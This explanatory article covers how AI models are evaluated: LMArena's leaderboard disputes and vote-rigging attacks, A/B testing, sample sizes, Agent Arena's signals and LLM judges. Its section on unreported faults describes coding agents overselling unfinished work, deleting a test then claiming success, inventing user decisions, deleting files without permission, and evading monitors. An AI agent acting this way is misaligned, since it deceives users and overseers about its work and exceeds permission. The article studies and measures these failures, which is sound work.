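Every battle sends a visitor's prompt to two models, and a developer that runs its own model can keep the prompts. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. A single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of battles on its busiest day, compared with at most 3.3% for a model from Reka, a small startup. Entering more variants also brings in more data. Cohere's share of the prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three.

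LMArena countered that open models accounted for 40.9% of battles and that the paper had undercounted them. The disagreement is mostly about which models count as open. The figure LMArena disputed, just under 9%, covers only models whose makers also meet a stricter definition of open source. Adding the paper's open-weight models brings the share to 38.6%, close to LMArena's number. LMArena also said that it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that the biggest companies often had several of them.

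Showing a model more often doesn't directly raise its score, because the Bradley–Terry model estimates how often a model wins, regardless of how many battles it has. LMArena has since added a reweighting step to its published ranking code so that models with fewer battles are treated fairly. More battles could still give a model's developer an advantage by showing it what visitors ask. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January.

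To estimate how much such data helps, Singh and colleagues gave three copies of a small model the same amount of training, but took 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples from Arena. An LLM judge then compared each copy's answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from the site.

| Share of training examples from Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam |
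|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper describes the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a relative gain of 112%. LMArena correctly replied that no human had voted in this experiment, so it couldn't show a 112% gain on the leaderboard. The flat exam score also doesn't prove that the model only learned patterns specific to the site. Training on real people's requests could make a model better at answering requests in general without teaching it more facts for an exam. To find out which happened, someone would have to test the three copies on requests from people who don't use Arena. The experiment does show that developers have good reason to want the site's data.

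#### Retired models

Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the site's code listed only 47 as retired. Retirement matters because the mix of prompts changes. English fell from more than 80% of prompts in April 2023 to close to 50% in January 2025. A model that was unusually good at Russian but retired early would keep a score from a time when few visitors wrote in Russian.

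The researchers simulated the problem with four models and two kinds of task. The first 1,000 battles came mostly from one kind of task and the next 1,000 mostly from the other. Retiring one model at the halfway point changed the final order of all four, compared with a run in which none retired. Open models had retired somewhat more often than closed ones (88–89% against 80%), so they were more likely to be left with an outdated score.

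### Rigged votes

People can also vote dishonestly. To promote one model, a cheat first has to recognize it behind the label "Model A", perhaps by a hidden statistical pattern in its wording or with a program that has learned its style. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found this approach slow because the site then had more than 190 models, and the favored one appeared in only about 1% of new battles.

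The same paper describes a faster method. Because all the scores depend on one another, a cheat can help a model by voting strategically in battles between other models, for example against its closest rivals. In experiments on about 1.7 million past votes, a few hundred rigged votes were enough to improve a model's rank. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimated that roughly a thousand votes could change the leaderboard if the site had no defenses. The researchers then worked with the platform's developers to add defenses.

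According to its leaderboard policy (LMArena, 2025), the site's protections by May 2025 included software to block bots, a daily limit on votes from one internet address, and a delay before publication so that staff could deal with problems by hand. The site also looked for voters whose choices differed unusually from everyone else's. Chiang and colleagues had tested an early version of this check on 25 suspicious users and 25 ordinary ones. At its stricter setting, it flagged 13 of the suspicious users and wrongly flagged one ordinary user.

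Both studies of rigging used simulations and date from January 2025. A few hundred false votes should matter less now that the site collects millions, at least for models with a long record. They could still distort the score of a new model with only 1,000 votes, at the stage when journalists and customers pay most attention to it.

### What Arena has changed

Arena has revised its rules several times since the criticism. The table compares the 2025 complaints with Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

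| Complaint in 2025 | Arena's rule in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Developers privately test many variants and release the best | Arena still permits this, "subject to our system's constraints". A score from private testing stays "preliminary" until enough people have voted after the release |
| The model on the leaderboard differs from the one on sale | For a model listed before its release, the developer must confirm in writing that the two are identical. Arena removes the model if they turn out to differ |
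| Models disappear from battles without notice | A public list names all models retired from battles |
| Some models appear far more often than others | Arena usually gives public models an equal chance, with adjustments for "leaderboard integrity" and users' experience, and reweights the votes |
| Outsiders can't check the ranking | The ranking code is public, and Arena releases part of the data |

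The rule about matching models directly addresses what happened with Maverick. It was already in the April version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026). The public list of retired models addresses another complaint, though it can't update an old model's score.

The complaint about private testing still stands. Singh and colleagues asked Arena to limit how many variants a developer can test at a time, for example to three, and to publish every variant's score permanently. Arena has done neither and still shares the results of private tests only with the developer. A reader who sees a new model in first place can't tell whether it was the only variant the company tested or the best of 30.

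The "preliminary" label is a partial remedy. In May 2025 it applied only when a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, and it lasted until 2,000 people had voted after the release. It now applies to any model that Arena tested anonymously before release, but the policy no longer says how many votes a model needs to lose the label. If Arena adds 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones, about 60% of any lucky gain remains, so LMArena's 11 points would shrink to about 7. Counting only votes from after the release would remove the lucky gain entirely. Arena can restrict votes by date, as it did in July 2026 when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on several leaderboards using only votes from July 1 onward.

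In its May 2025 policy, Arena said that from that July it would share all the votes behind the public leaderboard, so that anyone could reproduce it. Its current policy commits it to sharing only "a fraction" of the data. Outsiders can check how the calculation works and run it on the votes they have, but the policy doesn't guarantee them enough votes to reproduce today's ranking.

### Who votes, and on what

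Even without luck or cheating, a ranking would reflect the preferences of the people who visit the site. Chiang and colleagues expected most of them to be hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying out new models. In their first months of data, 77% of conversations were in English. Other languages have grown since, but visitors are still volunteers, not a random sample of the people who use AI at work.

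Arena users' interests show in their prompts. Singh and colleagues cite a sample of 33,000 Arena conversations with dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer. They also note that the site limited prompts to 12,000 characters. That limit would have excluded someone who wanted a summary of a long contract, though businesses use models for such work.

A single score also averages over very different tasks. In a 2024 study, Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b, then one of the best open models, on 30 prompts from each of several subjects, with an LLM judge choosing the winners. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the contests on programming games in Python but only 53.3% of those on movie recommendations, which are Bradley–Terry leads of almost 590 points and about 23 points. Thirty prompts give only rough estimates, but a game studio had good reason to pay for GPT-4,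 while a film website could have saved its money, and no overall score could have shown that difference.

Arena publishes separate rankings for some kinds of work, such as web development and questions about documents, and Agent Arena ranks agents partly by what users do in real sessions. Other researchers have used voting in specialized settings. *DSArena* (2026) mentions Copilot Arena, where programmers choose between suggestions in their own code editor, and SciArena, where people vote on long answers to scientific questions. *DSArena* covers data analysis. Its voters compare complete reports, see how each agent did the work, and explain their choice.

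These narrower rankings use voters and tasks closer to a particular product, but none of them includes the shop's refund policy, customers or harness. The shop's engineers could run three or four models from near the top of a suitable list on 200 old customer messages and ask the support staff to choose between unlabeled replies. The staff would be less varied than a public crowd, but they would know whether a reply would cause trouble later.

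Voters also judge only what they can see. Someone who likes a reply about mixing cleaning products may not know that the mixture gives off a poisonous gas. The founding paper measured how helpful people found the answers and left out safety, which, according to the paper, would need a parallel method. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that Arena now covers factual accuracy as well as preference. In October 2026 Arena also introduced an Alignment Index, which checks agents' sessions for faults such as unauthorized actions and false claims to have finished a task.

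### Money from the companies it ranks

Arena began as a university project and is now a business whose customers include the developers on its leaderboard. In September 2025 it started selling AI Evaluations, a service that gives model developers and other companies detailed analysis of how its community rates their models, with samples of the feedback and guaranteed delivery times. Its annualized revenue, meaning recent income scaled up to a full year, rose from $30 million around the end of 2025 to $100 million by June 2026. Constantin reports that the chief executive acknowledged this income depends on how much customers use the service and doesn't recur automatically, so Arena needs developers to keep ordering tests.

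The company raised $100 million in May 2025 and another $150 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $1.7 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026). In October it raised $200 million more at $3.1 billion. Arena said in the funding announcement, quoted by IT之家, that the world needs a neutral third party to check how AI behaves in real use.

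Arena's conflict of interest resembles that of credit-rating agencies, which are paid by the companies whose bonds they rate. Arena could favor a good customer without altering any votes, because it decides how many private variants the site has room for, how often each model appears, when to retire a model and how many new votes make a preliminary score final. A developer that spends millions on tests might reasonably hope for flexibility on any of these.

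When Arena launched its paid service, it promised to evaluate all models by the same method regardless of commercial interest, to keep the leaderboard free, and to offer flexible prices to nonprofits and makers of open-weight models. It also has a strong business reason to treat models equally, because its paying customers compete with one another, and companies like OpenAI or Google would have little use for a ranking that their rivals could buy. None of the evidence from 2025 shows that a payment changed a score, and Singh and colleagues collected theirs before the paid service existed.

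However, the unequal access they described is more worrying now that Arena has paying customers. Developers and customers who lose confidence in Arena also have one fewer alternative, since its rival Yupp has closed. If Arena released all its votes, outsiders could check whether the published scores follow from them. To check whether paying customers got more chances than everyone else, they would also need a record of how many variants each developer tested, and when.

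## The case for measuring live use

To learn whether shorter replies help customers, the shop has to see what customers do after reading one. A customer may return the item before the deadline, write again two days later, or give up and dispute the charge with her bank, and neither automated tests nor volunteers' votes can show which of these happens.

Watching customers doesn't by itself show whether a new prompt changed their behavior. Suppose the shop switches everyone to short replies on December 1, and repeat contacts rise by a fifth. The new prompt may be the cause, but so may Christmas, when more parcels arrive late. The shop could instead offer short replies as an option, but the customers who choose them are probably in more of a hurry than the rest. Random assignment solves both problems. If chance decides which version a customer gets, the two groups contain roughly the same mix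 of hurried and patient people, and Christmas or a failure at the model's supplier affects both. If the rate of repeat contacts still differs between the groups by more than chance would explain, the prompt is the cause.

Experienced teams are often wrong about what users will like. At Spotify, only about 12% of A/B tests lead the company to ship a change that had a positive result. About 64% teach the team something, for example by ruling out an idea. Teams roll back about 42% of experiments to prevent harm to secondary metrics such as session length, crash rates or the share of users who stay. These categories overlap, since an experiment rolled back because of a regression also counts as learning.

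Spotify adds that no automated evaluation had flagged the harm behind those rollbacks. But its figures cover all its experiments, not only those on language model features, and a new menu may never have gone through the kind of test suite used for a support assistant. So the shop can't use the 42% to estimate how often a good suite would miss harm to its customers. The figures do show that most changes disappoint when they reach users, even at a company experienced at designing them.

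Spotify's engineers describe a team whose LLM judge flags recommendations that don't suit the user. After the team fixes the problem, the judge can confirm that fewer bad recommendations remain, but it can't show whether users trust the service more and are less likely to cancel. To find that out, the team has to compare users who received the fix with users who didn't.

### Running an A/B test

The shop's engineers first choose one main measure. They might use task completion, the share of customers who get their refund, return or answer and don't write about it again within seven days. Suppose it stands at 60%. They also choose guardrail metrics, such as cancelled orders, mistaken refunds and requests for a human, and set a limit for each. They might decide to reject the new prompt if cancelled orders rise by more than half a percentage point. Making these choices in advance stops anyone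 from searching through 30 measures afterwards for one that improved.

The engineers then work out how many customers they need, and software assigns each customer to a version. The software often does this by scrambling the customer's account number and the experiment's name into a number from 0 to 99. Customers with numbers below 50 get the old prompt, and the others get the new one. A customer who returns a week later gets the same version. If the software assigned each conversation separately, one person could see both versions, and a bad reply from the old prompt might lead to a complaint that counted against the new one.

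While the test runs, the team should watch for serious harm but not stop as soon as the new version looks better, because early results vary widely by chance. If the team checked ten times at equal intervals and stopped at the first statistically significant result, a change with no effect would seem to have one about 19% of the time instead of 5%. Some statistical methods allow frequent checks, but they need more users. The test should also cover whole weeks, because people who write on Sunday night may have different problems from those who write on Monday morning.

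When the experiment ends, the engineers first compare the sizes of the groups. If customers were meant to be split evenly but one group has 37,500 and the other has 35,000, something is wrong. The new version may have crashed for some customers before the software could record them, and leaving them out would make it look better than it is.

If the sizes match, the engineers compare the outcomes. Suppose 60% of 37,500 customers completed their task with the old prompt, and 61% of another 37,500 did so with the new one. The estimated gain is one percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 1.7 points. The team then checks each guardrail against its limit.

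Guardrails can raise false alarms, so some of Spotify's rollbacks may have been unnecessary. With ten independent guardrails, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless change would set off at least one alarm about 40% of the time. Stricter thresholds reduce this risk but make real harm harder to detect.

The two groups can also affect each other. If short replies lead more customers to ask for a human, the queue for the shop's staff gets longer for everyone, including customers with the old prompt, so the comparison understates the harm.

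### How many users an experiment needs

For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, such as completing a task, this rule gives the number of users needed in each group:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the current rate and p₂ is the rate the team wants to detect. The rule gives a test 80% power at the 5% level, which means the test has an 80% chance of a significant result if the change moves the rate from p₁ to p₂, and a 5% chance if the change has no effect.

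The number 7.84 comes from these two percentages. A difference is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, where the standard error is the typical size of the chance variation. For 80% of tests to reach that threshold, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. The total is 2.8 standard errors, and 2.8 squared is 7.84.

To detect a rise from 60% to 61%, the engineers need about 37,500 users per group. They calculate this by adding 0.60 × 0.40 and 0.61 × 0.39 to get 0.4779, dividing by 0.01 squared, and multiplying by 7.84. The last column below shows how long a shop would need if 300 new customers a week wrote to its assistant.

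| Rise in task completion | Users needed per group | Time for 300 customers a week |
|---|---|---|
| 60% to 70% | about 350 | 2–3 weeks |
| 60% to 65% | about 1,470 | 10 weeks |
| 60% to 62% | about 9,300 | 14 months |
| 60% to 61% | about 37,500 | nearly 5 years |

Detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many users. A service with a million users a week could enroll 75,000 people in half a day, though it should still run the test for at least a week. The shop can use A/B tests only for changes with large effects.

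Guardrail metrics that track rare events also need many users. To detect a rise in cancelled orders from 2% to 2.5%, the shop would need about 13,800 customers per group. A test with 1,470 per group, enough to detect a five-point gain in completion, would detect that rise only about 15% of the time. Finding no harm in a small test is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

### Canaries, monitoring and complaints

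A team with too few users for an experiment can still learn from live use with a simpler method, such as a canary release. It might send 5% of conversations to the new version and compare failed refunds, error messages and waiting times with those of the old one. This works well for obvious faults, since by the same rule a test needs only about 2,300 conversations per group to detect a rise in failed tool calls from 1% to 2%.

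However, canary groups are often not chosen at random. Many companies start with their own staff, one region or one set of servers, so a difference in results may come from the people or machines rather than from the change.

Monitoring covers every user and can reveal an outage within minutes. But it tracks only what the engineers thought to record, and it can't separate the effect of a new prompt from the effect of a busy season. The records can also be ambiguous. A customer who stops replying may have the answer she needed, or may have given up and phoned instead.

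Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons let users give feedback directly, but few people click them, and those who do aren't typical. Suppose 900 of 1,000 customers are satisfied and 100 are not. If 1% of the satisfied customers click thumbs-up and 20% of the dissatisfied ones click thumbs-down, the result is 9 positive ratings and 20 negative ones. The feedback would be 69% negative even though 90% of customers were satisfied.

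Changes in the ratings over time are more useful than their level at any one time, as long as people's clicking habits stay the same. Moving the rating buttons to a more visible place can change those habits suddenly. Ratings are more reliable within an A/B test, but the new version may still affect who clicks. If short replies let satisfied customers leave sooner, fewer of them may stay to give a rating.

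A thumbs-down also rarely shows what went wrong. The reply may have been false or rude, or it may have correctly stated a refund policy that the customer dislikes. The shop can ask for a reason, but even fewer people will give one.

Bug reports contain the most detail. A good one describes what happened and often lets an engineer reproduce the fault and write a test for it. But a user has to notice the problem, blame the product and think a report is worth the trouble. Programmers who use a coding assistant all day often report faults. A customer given the wrong return deadline may not find out until the shop refuses the return, and one wrongly told that she isn't owed a refund may never find out. Reports can also make a fault seem bigger than it is if it annoys a small, vocal group.

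### Agent Arena

Arena, best known for having people vote on pairs of answers, now also runs a continuous experiment on people's real work. In Agent Mode, which opened on June 4, 2026 (Arena, *Product Changelog*, 2026), users can give an agent a whole job, such as building a website or researching a subject. The agent can search the web, write files and run commands, and the user can correct it as it works, sometimes over hundreds of messages.

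Arena randomly picks the model that runs each session. Users work with one agent at a time and don't learn which model they had, even after giving feedback. The ranking compares outcomes across sessions, so nobody has to choose between two answers. Since an update on November 18, 2026, Arena has scored models on four signals:

| Signal | What Arena measures |
|---|---|
| Task completion | The user's last click on an approve or disapprove button for each task |
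| Praise vs complaint | Whether the user's messages contain more explicit praise than explicit complaints during a task |
| Steerability | Whether the agent's next response after a correction satisfies the user |
| Bash reliability | How few attempts the agent needs to recover after its own mistake makes a typed command fail |

The first version of the leaderboard had a fifth signal, which penalized agents for calling tools that don't exist. Arena dropped it in the update.

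For each signal, Arena estimates a treatment effect, meaning the difference that using a particular model makes. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

effect of model *m* = average outcome with model *m* − average outcome across all models

The second average normally gives every model equal weight, however many sessions each has run. Suppose three models complete 70%, 60% and 50% of tasks. The average is 60%, so their effects are +10, 0 and −10 points. If a fourth model that completes 80% is added, the average rises to 65% and the first model's effect falls to +5, even though it still completes 70% of tasks. The gaps between the original three models' effects stay the same.

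Arena gives more weight to recent sessions and calculates a 95% confidence interval for each estimate. A model's overall score is the plain average of its scores on the four signals. The same method can test several parts of an agent at once. If Arena picked the model and the system prompt independently at random, every session would provide evidence about both. So far the rankings compare only the main model, which decides when to use tools. The shop could use the same design to test short replies and a new model on the same customers.

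Few product teams could collect as much data as Arena. In one week, Arena recorded 160,480 tasks in 128,244 sessions, and users downloaded files from their workspaces more than 50,000 times. By August 13, Arena (2026) had ranked 49 models based on 1,793,983 sessions. Claude Opus 5 led the models on Arena's chart of performance against cost, at 12.19% above the average model.

On November 22, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), which now shows scores as index points, listed 69 models and 1,064,228 sessions. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 1,487 points, 107 more than second-placed Claude Opus 5.5. But Claude Sonnet 5.5 came first on task completion alone, with 1,346 points to Fable's 1,338. The median cost per task was $33.11 for Fable and $8.38 for Sonnet. A team that mainly wants users to confirm that the job is done might reasonably choose Sonnet, although it ranks third on the full index.

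The equal weights are hard to justify. An agent's skill at recovering from its own failed commands counts as much as whether the user says the task is finished, and many users never look at the commands. Counting how an agent responds to people has better support. *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,201 votes on 12 agents that operate a computer. Correctness influenced users' preferences most, but users also favored agents that interacted well and corrected their own mistakes, even among agents that completed similar numbers of tasks.

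Random assignment gives each model similar users, but the users who leave feedback may still differ between models. Suppose two models each do 60 out of 100 tasks well, and half of the satisfied users click approve, giving each model 30 approvals. One model's failures are obvious, and 20 users click disapprove. The other's are so tedious that most users leave without clicking, and only 10 click disapprove. If Arena counts only tasks with a click, the models score 60% and 75%, even though they did equally well.

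Arena may also switch to another model partway through a session if a response is likely to fail and break the session. This helps the user, but it means that a different model finishes some of the first model's worst sessions. If Arena credits those sessions to the first model, the replacement's good work raises the first model's score, while excluding them leaves some of the first model's failures out of the score.

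### Arena's visitors and a product's own users

Even a perfect experiment on Arena would measure a model's effect only on Arena's users. The site is free for individuals, as IT之家 reports, so it probably attracts many people who don't have a paid agent at work. Many companies don't let staff upload confidential contracts or customer records to an outside site, so work on those documents will be rare there. Users have been able to connect their code on GitHub only since August 2026, and their Gmail and Google Drive only since late October. Before then, people did little work on Arena that depended on their existing mail and files.

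The tasks are still much closer to real work than typical benchmark questions are. In the week Arena described, 17.5% of tasks involved writing code, 10.8% research, 10.6% planning and 9.1% creating documents. One of the heaviest users was building an autopilot for an underwater vehicle. People who need the result also have good reason to check it.

A company that makes a general coding agent could therefore learn a lot from the Coding Index, but the shop would learn less. Its customers didn't choose to use an agent, and many of them are already upset when they start typing. Bash reliability also makes up a quarter of the score, though the shop's assistant never runs commands.

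In September 2026, Arena reported tests of 21 combinations of models and harnesses for coding, and found that the choice of harness could change the cost significantly even when success rates were similar. A company that runs Sonnet 5.5 in its own software may therefore pay much more or less than the $8.38 figure for a typical coding task.

### Faults that users don't report

Users can judge only what they notice. If a coding agent falsely claims to have run all the tests, a busy programmer may believe it and click approve. Arena has seen agents present incomplete work as finished in its own sessions and calls this bluffing. When a user believes the bluff, the agent's score for task completion goes up.

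To find such faults, someone has to compare what the agent told the user with what it did. A person might review a few dozen long transcripts a day, so researchers have begun to use LLM judges to read real sessions in bulk.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) applied this method to about 8,600 coding sessions. Zhang works at Transluce, a research organization that makes software for analyzing agents' transcripts. The study looked for overselling, which means making the work sound more complete or better tested than it was. It also looked for monitor evasion, which means weakening a check on the agent's work without the user's permission.

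The researchers gave Claude Fable a description of each behavior and some annotated examples, and had it draft detailed instructions for a judge. They revised the instructions by hand, tried them on 100 random sessions and read cases the judge marked as severe. GPT-5.6 Sol then argued against each severe verdict, and the researchers reviewed the disagreements and revised the instructions again. Claude Opus 5 was the final judge. For each claim an agent made about its work, the judge looked for evidence in the transcript, such as the output of tests the agent said it ran.

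A case counted as severe if the behavior was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going straight into a live product. In one case of overselling, an agent updating a set of tests deleted one it couldn't convert, then reported that it had converted the tests. In another, the agent's tool for asking the user questions was broken and returned 16 empty answers. The agent invented a user decision for each one and saved the decisions in a file for other agents to follow.

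Zhang found severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection, and severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of 4,990. In the Transluce team's own coding sessions, severe overselling appeared in 0.1% of 3,627 sessions, and severe monitor evasion was too rare to register. The gap suggests that these rates depend heavily on who uses the agents, for what work and with which models, so the 1.8% shouldn't be taken as the rate for coding agents in general.

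SWE-chat's users are also unusual. They are programmers with public projects who agreed to publish their session logs, and *SWE-chat* (2026) describes them as early adopters who may not represent others. Collecting more sessions doesn't solve this problem. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combined 5,785 sessions from SWE-chat with 14,789 from chat histories that programmers had saved in their GitHub projects, but both sources lack code that companies keep private.

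A few people can dominate such a collection. One user accounted for almost half of the severe monitor evasion in Zhang's study, possibly because that user's projects had unusually explicit review rules for agents to break. The judge may also have missed many cases, because it marked a case as severe only on strong evidence and had more trouble detecting what an agent had left out without saying so than what it had done. Zhang also warns against using the results to compare models, since programmers chose their own models and used them for different tasks.

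Arena can make that comparison more fairly, because it assigns models at random. Its Alignment Index, introduced on October 8, 2026, covers 27 models and 90,000 real sessions. The index counts three kinds of failure, which Arena defines as follows:

- An unauthorized action goes beyond what the user asked for or permitted.
- A false attribution credits the user with something that contradicts the evidence. The agent that invented 16 decisions did this.
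- A deceptive completion is a claim that a task is finished when it isn't.

Arena reported that GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the best models, and that newer generations generally did better than older ones. Even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they hadn't. A user's approval could easily hide these serious faults.

The index is more useful for showing that such failures happen than for distinguishing models with similar scores. If Arena divided the sessions evenly, each model would have about 3,300. A failure in 1% of a model's sessions would then have a margin of error of about a third of a percentage point, so 1% and 1.3% would be hard to tell apart. The definitions also leave room for judgment, because users may disagree about whether an agent should tidy a folder while fixing a file, and the transcript doesn't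 always show what the user would have allowed. The shop could check its own conversations in the same way, looking for replies that promise a refund when the database has no record of one.

### The costs of live measurement

Live testing exposes some users to a new version before anyone knows whether it is good. If the shop were large enough to test short replies on 37,500 customers, and the new prompt lowered task completion by two points, about 750 people would leave without the help they would otherwise have received. A canary release does little to limit this harm, because the team can detect a two-point drop only by exposing thousands of people to it.

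Experiments also take time. A shop that tested a prompt with one model for ten weeks might want to switch to another before the results arrived, and the prompt could work differently with the new model. A large company has enough users to run hundreds of experiments at once, but the shop has only 300 customers a week, so it has to limit its experiments to the few questions that matter most.

Some effects appear only after the test has ended. The shop's main measure covers seven days, but a customer may have 30 days to return an item, and a missing instruction may not cause trouble until the fourth week. An early gain can also fade as the novelty of a change wears off. A flattering assistant may please users for weeks before they notice that its advice is poor. Users in OpenAI's A/B test seemed to like the GPT-4o update that the company soon withdrew.

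To catch slow effects, a company can release the new version to most people and keep a small random group on the old one for several months. The team then has to maintain two versions, and if the change is an improvement, the small group goes without it. This works best for services with many users. If the shop kept 5% of its customers on the old prompt for six months, that group would contain about 390 people, too few to reliably detect a difference in task completion smaller than about seven percentage points.

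## Do automated scores predict votes and real use?

At 300 customers a week, the shop can run about five A/B tests a year, and each can detect only a large effect, such as a five-point change in task completion. If an overnight test reliably predicted what customers would do, the shop could decide most changes from its score and run experiments only to check that the predictions still held. Model developers would like a similar way to predict Arena's votes, which take days to collect.

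Votes are easier to predict than customer behavior because there are millions of past Arena votes to learn from. Customer behavior depends on the particular product, and often on what happens days after the reply.

### Predicting votes on a new model

Arena's shortcut, AutoEval, scores a new model in under an hour. It uses a reward model, which predicts, as a single number, how much people would like an answer to a given prompt. Arena trained the reward model on millions of votes, so answers that won their battles tend to get higher numbers than answers that lost.

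To score a new model, the software samples prompts and answers from live battles and has the new model answer the same prompts. The reward model then rates both answers, and the difference between the ratings gives the chance that a voter would prefer the new one:

P(new answer wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*ₙₑᵥᵥ − *r*ₒₗd)))

If the new answer gets 2.0 and the old one 1.5, the software records 62% of a vote for the new model and 38% for its opponent. Arena combines these fractional votes with people's votes on other models and calculates the scores as usual. It labels the result "AutoEval" until enough people have voted.

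Arena tested AutoEval by training its reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and using it to score every model released after that. This is a sound design because the reward model could not have learned from votes on the models it scored. The rank correlation with the live leaderboard was above 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. AutoEval also chose the better model in more than 90% of pairs whose live scores were more than 10 points apart, and in all pairs more than 15 points apart. If the 90% figure includes the pairs more than 15 points apart, all the errors it counts were in pairs 10 to 15 points apart, and accuracy on those pairs could be well below 90%.

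Few companies have millions of votes to train on. In *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, Kargi and Salinas (2026) tried to predict Arena scores with ordinary LLM judges instead. They gave each of eight judges about 25,000 past battles between 55 models. Each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders and graded both answers from 1 to 10 on six criteria, including factuality and clarity.

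The usual method counts any lead in the average grade as a full win, so a lead of 0.2 counts as much as a lead of 6. Kargi and Salinas turned each lead into a probability:

P(a person prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β*s*))

Here *s* is A's lead over B, and β is a number fitted to people's votes on other models. The fitted value ranged from 0.36 to 0.60, depending on the judge. If β is 0.5, a one-point lead means a 62% chance that a person would agree that A is better, and a four-point lead means an 88% chance.

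Suppose a judge grades model A one point higher than model B on 80% of prompts and one point lower on the rest. Counting each lead as a full win would put A 241 rating points ahead. A would be 51 points ahead if each lead counted as the probability that people prefer the higher-graded answer, because a small lead only weakly predicts what people prefer. Counting full wins therefore rates strong models too high and weak ones too low.

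The change cut the average error from 45.9 rating points to 17.9. Much of the gain came from trusting the judge less. In a related test, counting every win as 75% of a win, however large the lead, gave an average error of 17.5, but Kargi and Salinas could tell that 75% was the best figure only after seeing the results.

An error of 17.9 points is about what chance alone would produce with 240 human votes. An estimate with that much error is useful to a developer who has no votes yet, but Arena requires 1,000 votes before it lists a model.

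#### How far off a single estimate might be

A developer also needs to know how wrong the estimate for its own model might be. Kargi and Salinas used a method called conformal prediction, which bases the margin of error on the method's past mistakes:

1. They took 27 models whose scores from human votes were known and estimated each score with the judge.
2. They divided each error by the estimate's standard error, which shows how much it varies with the choice of battles.
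3. They sorted the 27 ratios and took the 26th smallest, which is enough to cover at least 90% of new models from the same population.
4. They multiplied a new model's standard error by that ratio to get its margin.

On the other 28 models, the intervals contained the human score more than 90% of the time. But a typical interval was 74 to 143 points wide, depending on the judge. Even with the best judges, an estimate of 1450 has an interval of about 1413 to 1487, which could include dozens of models on a crowded leaderboard.

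The guarantee also depends on new models resembling the old ones. When Kargi and Salinas reused their margins on a collection with newer models, the 90% intervals contained the right score only 71% of the time. Recalculating the margins raised this to 94%, but required human scores for models in the newer collection. A team that wants to replace votes this way therefore still needs some new votes to judge how reliable the replacement is.

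### What a high correlation can hide

A correlation above 0.98 sounds nearly perfect. But it covers models of very different strength, and a team usually has to choose between two that are close. In this invented example, eight models form four close pairs:

| Model | Score from votes | Automated score | Rank from votes | Automated rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1500 | 1495 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 1494 | 1499 | 2 | 1 |
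| C | 1420 | 1416 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 1415 | 1421 | 4 | 3 |
| E | 1330 | 1324 | 5 | 6 |
| F | 1325 | 1329 | 6 | 5 |
| G | 1240 | 1236 | 7 | 8 |
| H | 1236 | 1241 | 8 | 7 |

No automated score is off by more than 6 points, yet all four pairs are in the wrong order. A common measure of rank correlation, Spearman's, is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Each *d* in the table is 1, so the correlation is 1 − 48/504, or 0.90. With 40 models in 20 such pairs, the correlation would be 0.996, even though the automated score would rank the wrong model higher in every pair.

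These mistakes would hardly matter to a team that cared only about votes, because voters would prefer A to B in just 50.9% of battles. But the shop cares about refunds, and two models with nearly equal overall scores can differ a lot on those.

The two studies also do not cover the shop's decision, because they compared different models and the shop is comparing two prompts on the same model. A reward model that can separate strong models from weak ones may not detect that a shorter reply leaves out the return deadline.

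In Kargi and Salinas's results, a judge and the human voter gave the same verdict in only 44–48% of single battles, counting ties as a verdict. When both picked a winner, they agreed 72–78% of the time. The same judges still ranked the 55 models well, with correlations from 0.87 to 0.98, because random mistakes cancel out over hundreds of battles. The shop could use such a judge to compare averages over many conversations, but it shouldn't rely on the judge's verdict on any single conversation.

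Some mistakes don't cancel out across votes because many voters make them. Voters in Arena's early battles missed factual errors, and a reward model trained on such votes could learn to reward confident wrong answers. It would probably also have given a high score to the chatty version of Llama 4 Maverick, which voters liked. Voters' standards also change, so Arena has to balance its many old votes against recent ones in training.

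Developers can also train their models to score well on the predictor. Arena (2026) used five million votes and written criteria to train the image generator FLUX.2-dev, which rose to second place on the live leaderboard. This is good evidence that automated scores can track votes, since real people preferred the new pictures. But this training can also teach the model whatever voters like, including things that don't help a product's users.

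### Biases in LLM judges

LLM judges add biases of their own, such as position bias, which is favoring an answer because of where it appears. When Kargi and Salinas used Qwen3-32B to judge battles in French, swapping the order of the answers reversed its choice of winner in 46.8% of comparisons. The standard remedy is to run every comparison in both orders and either average the grades or record a tie when the winner changes.

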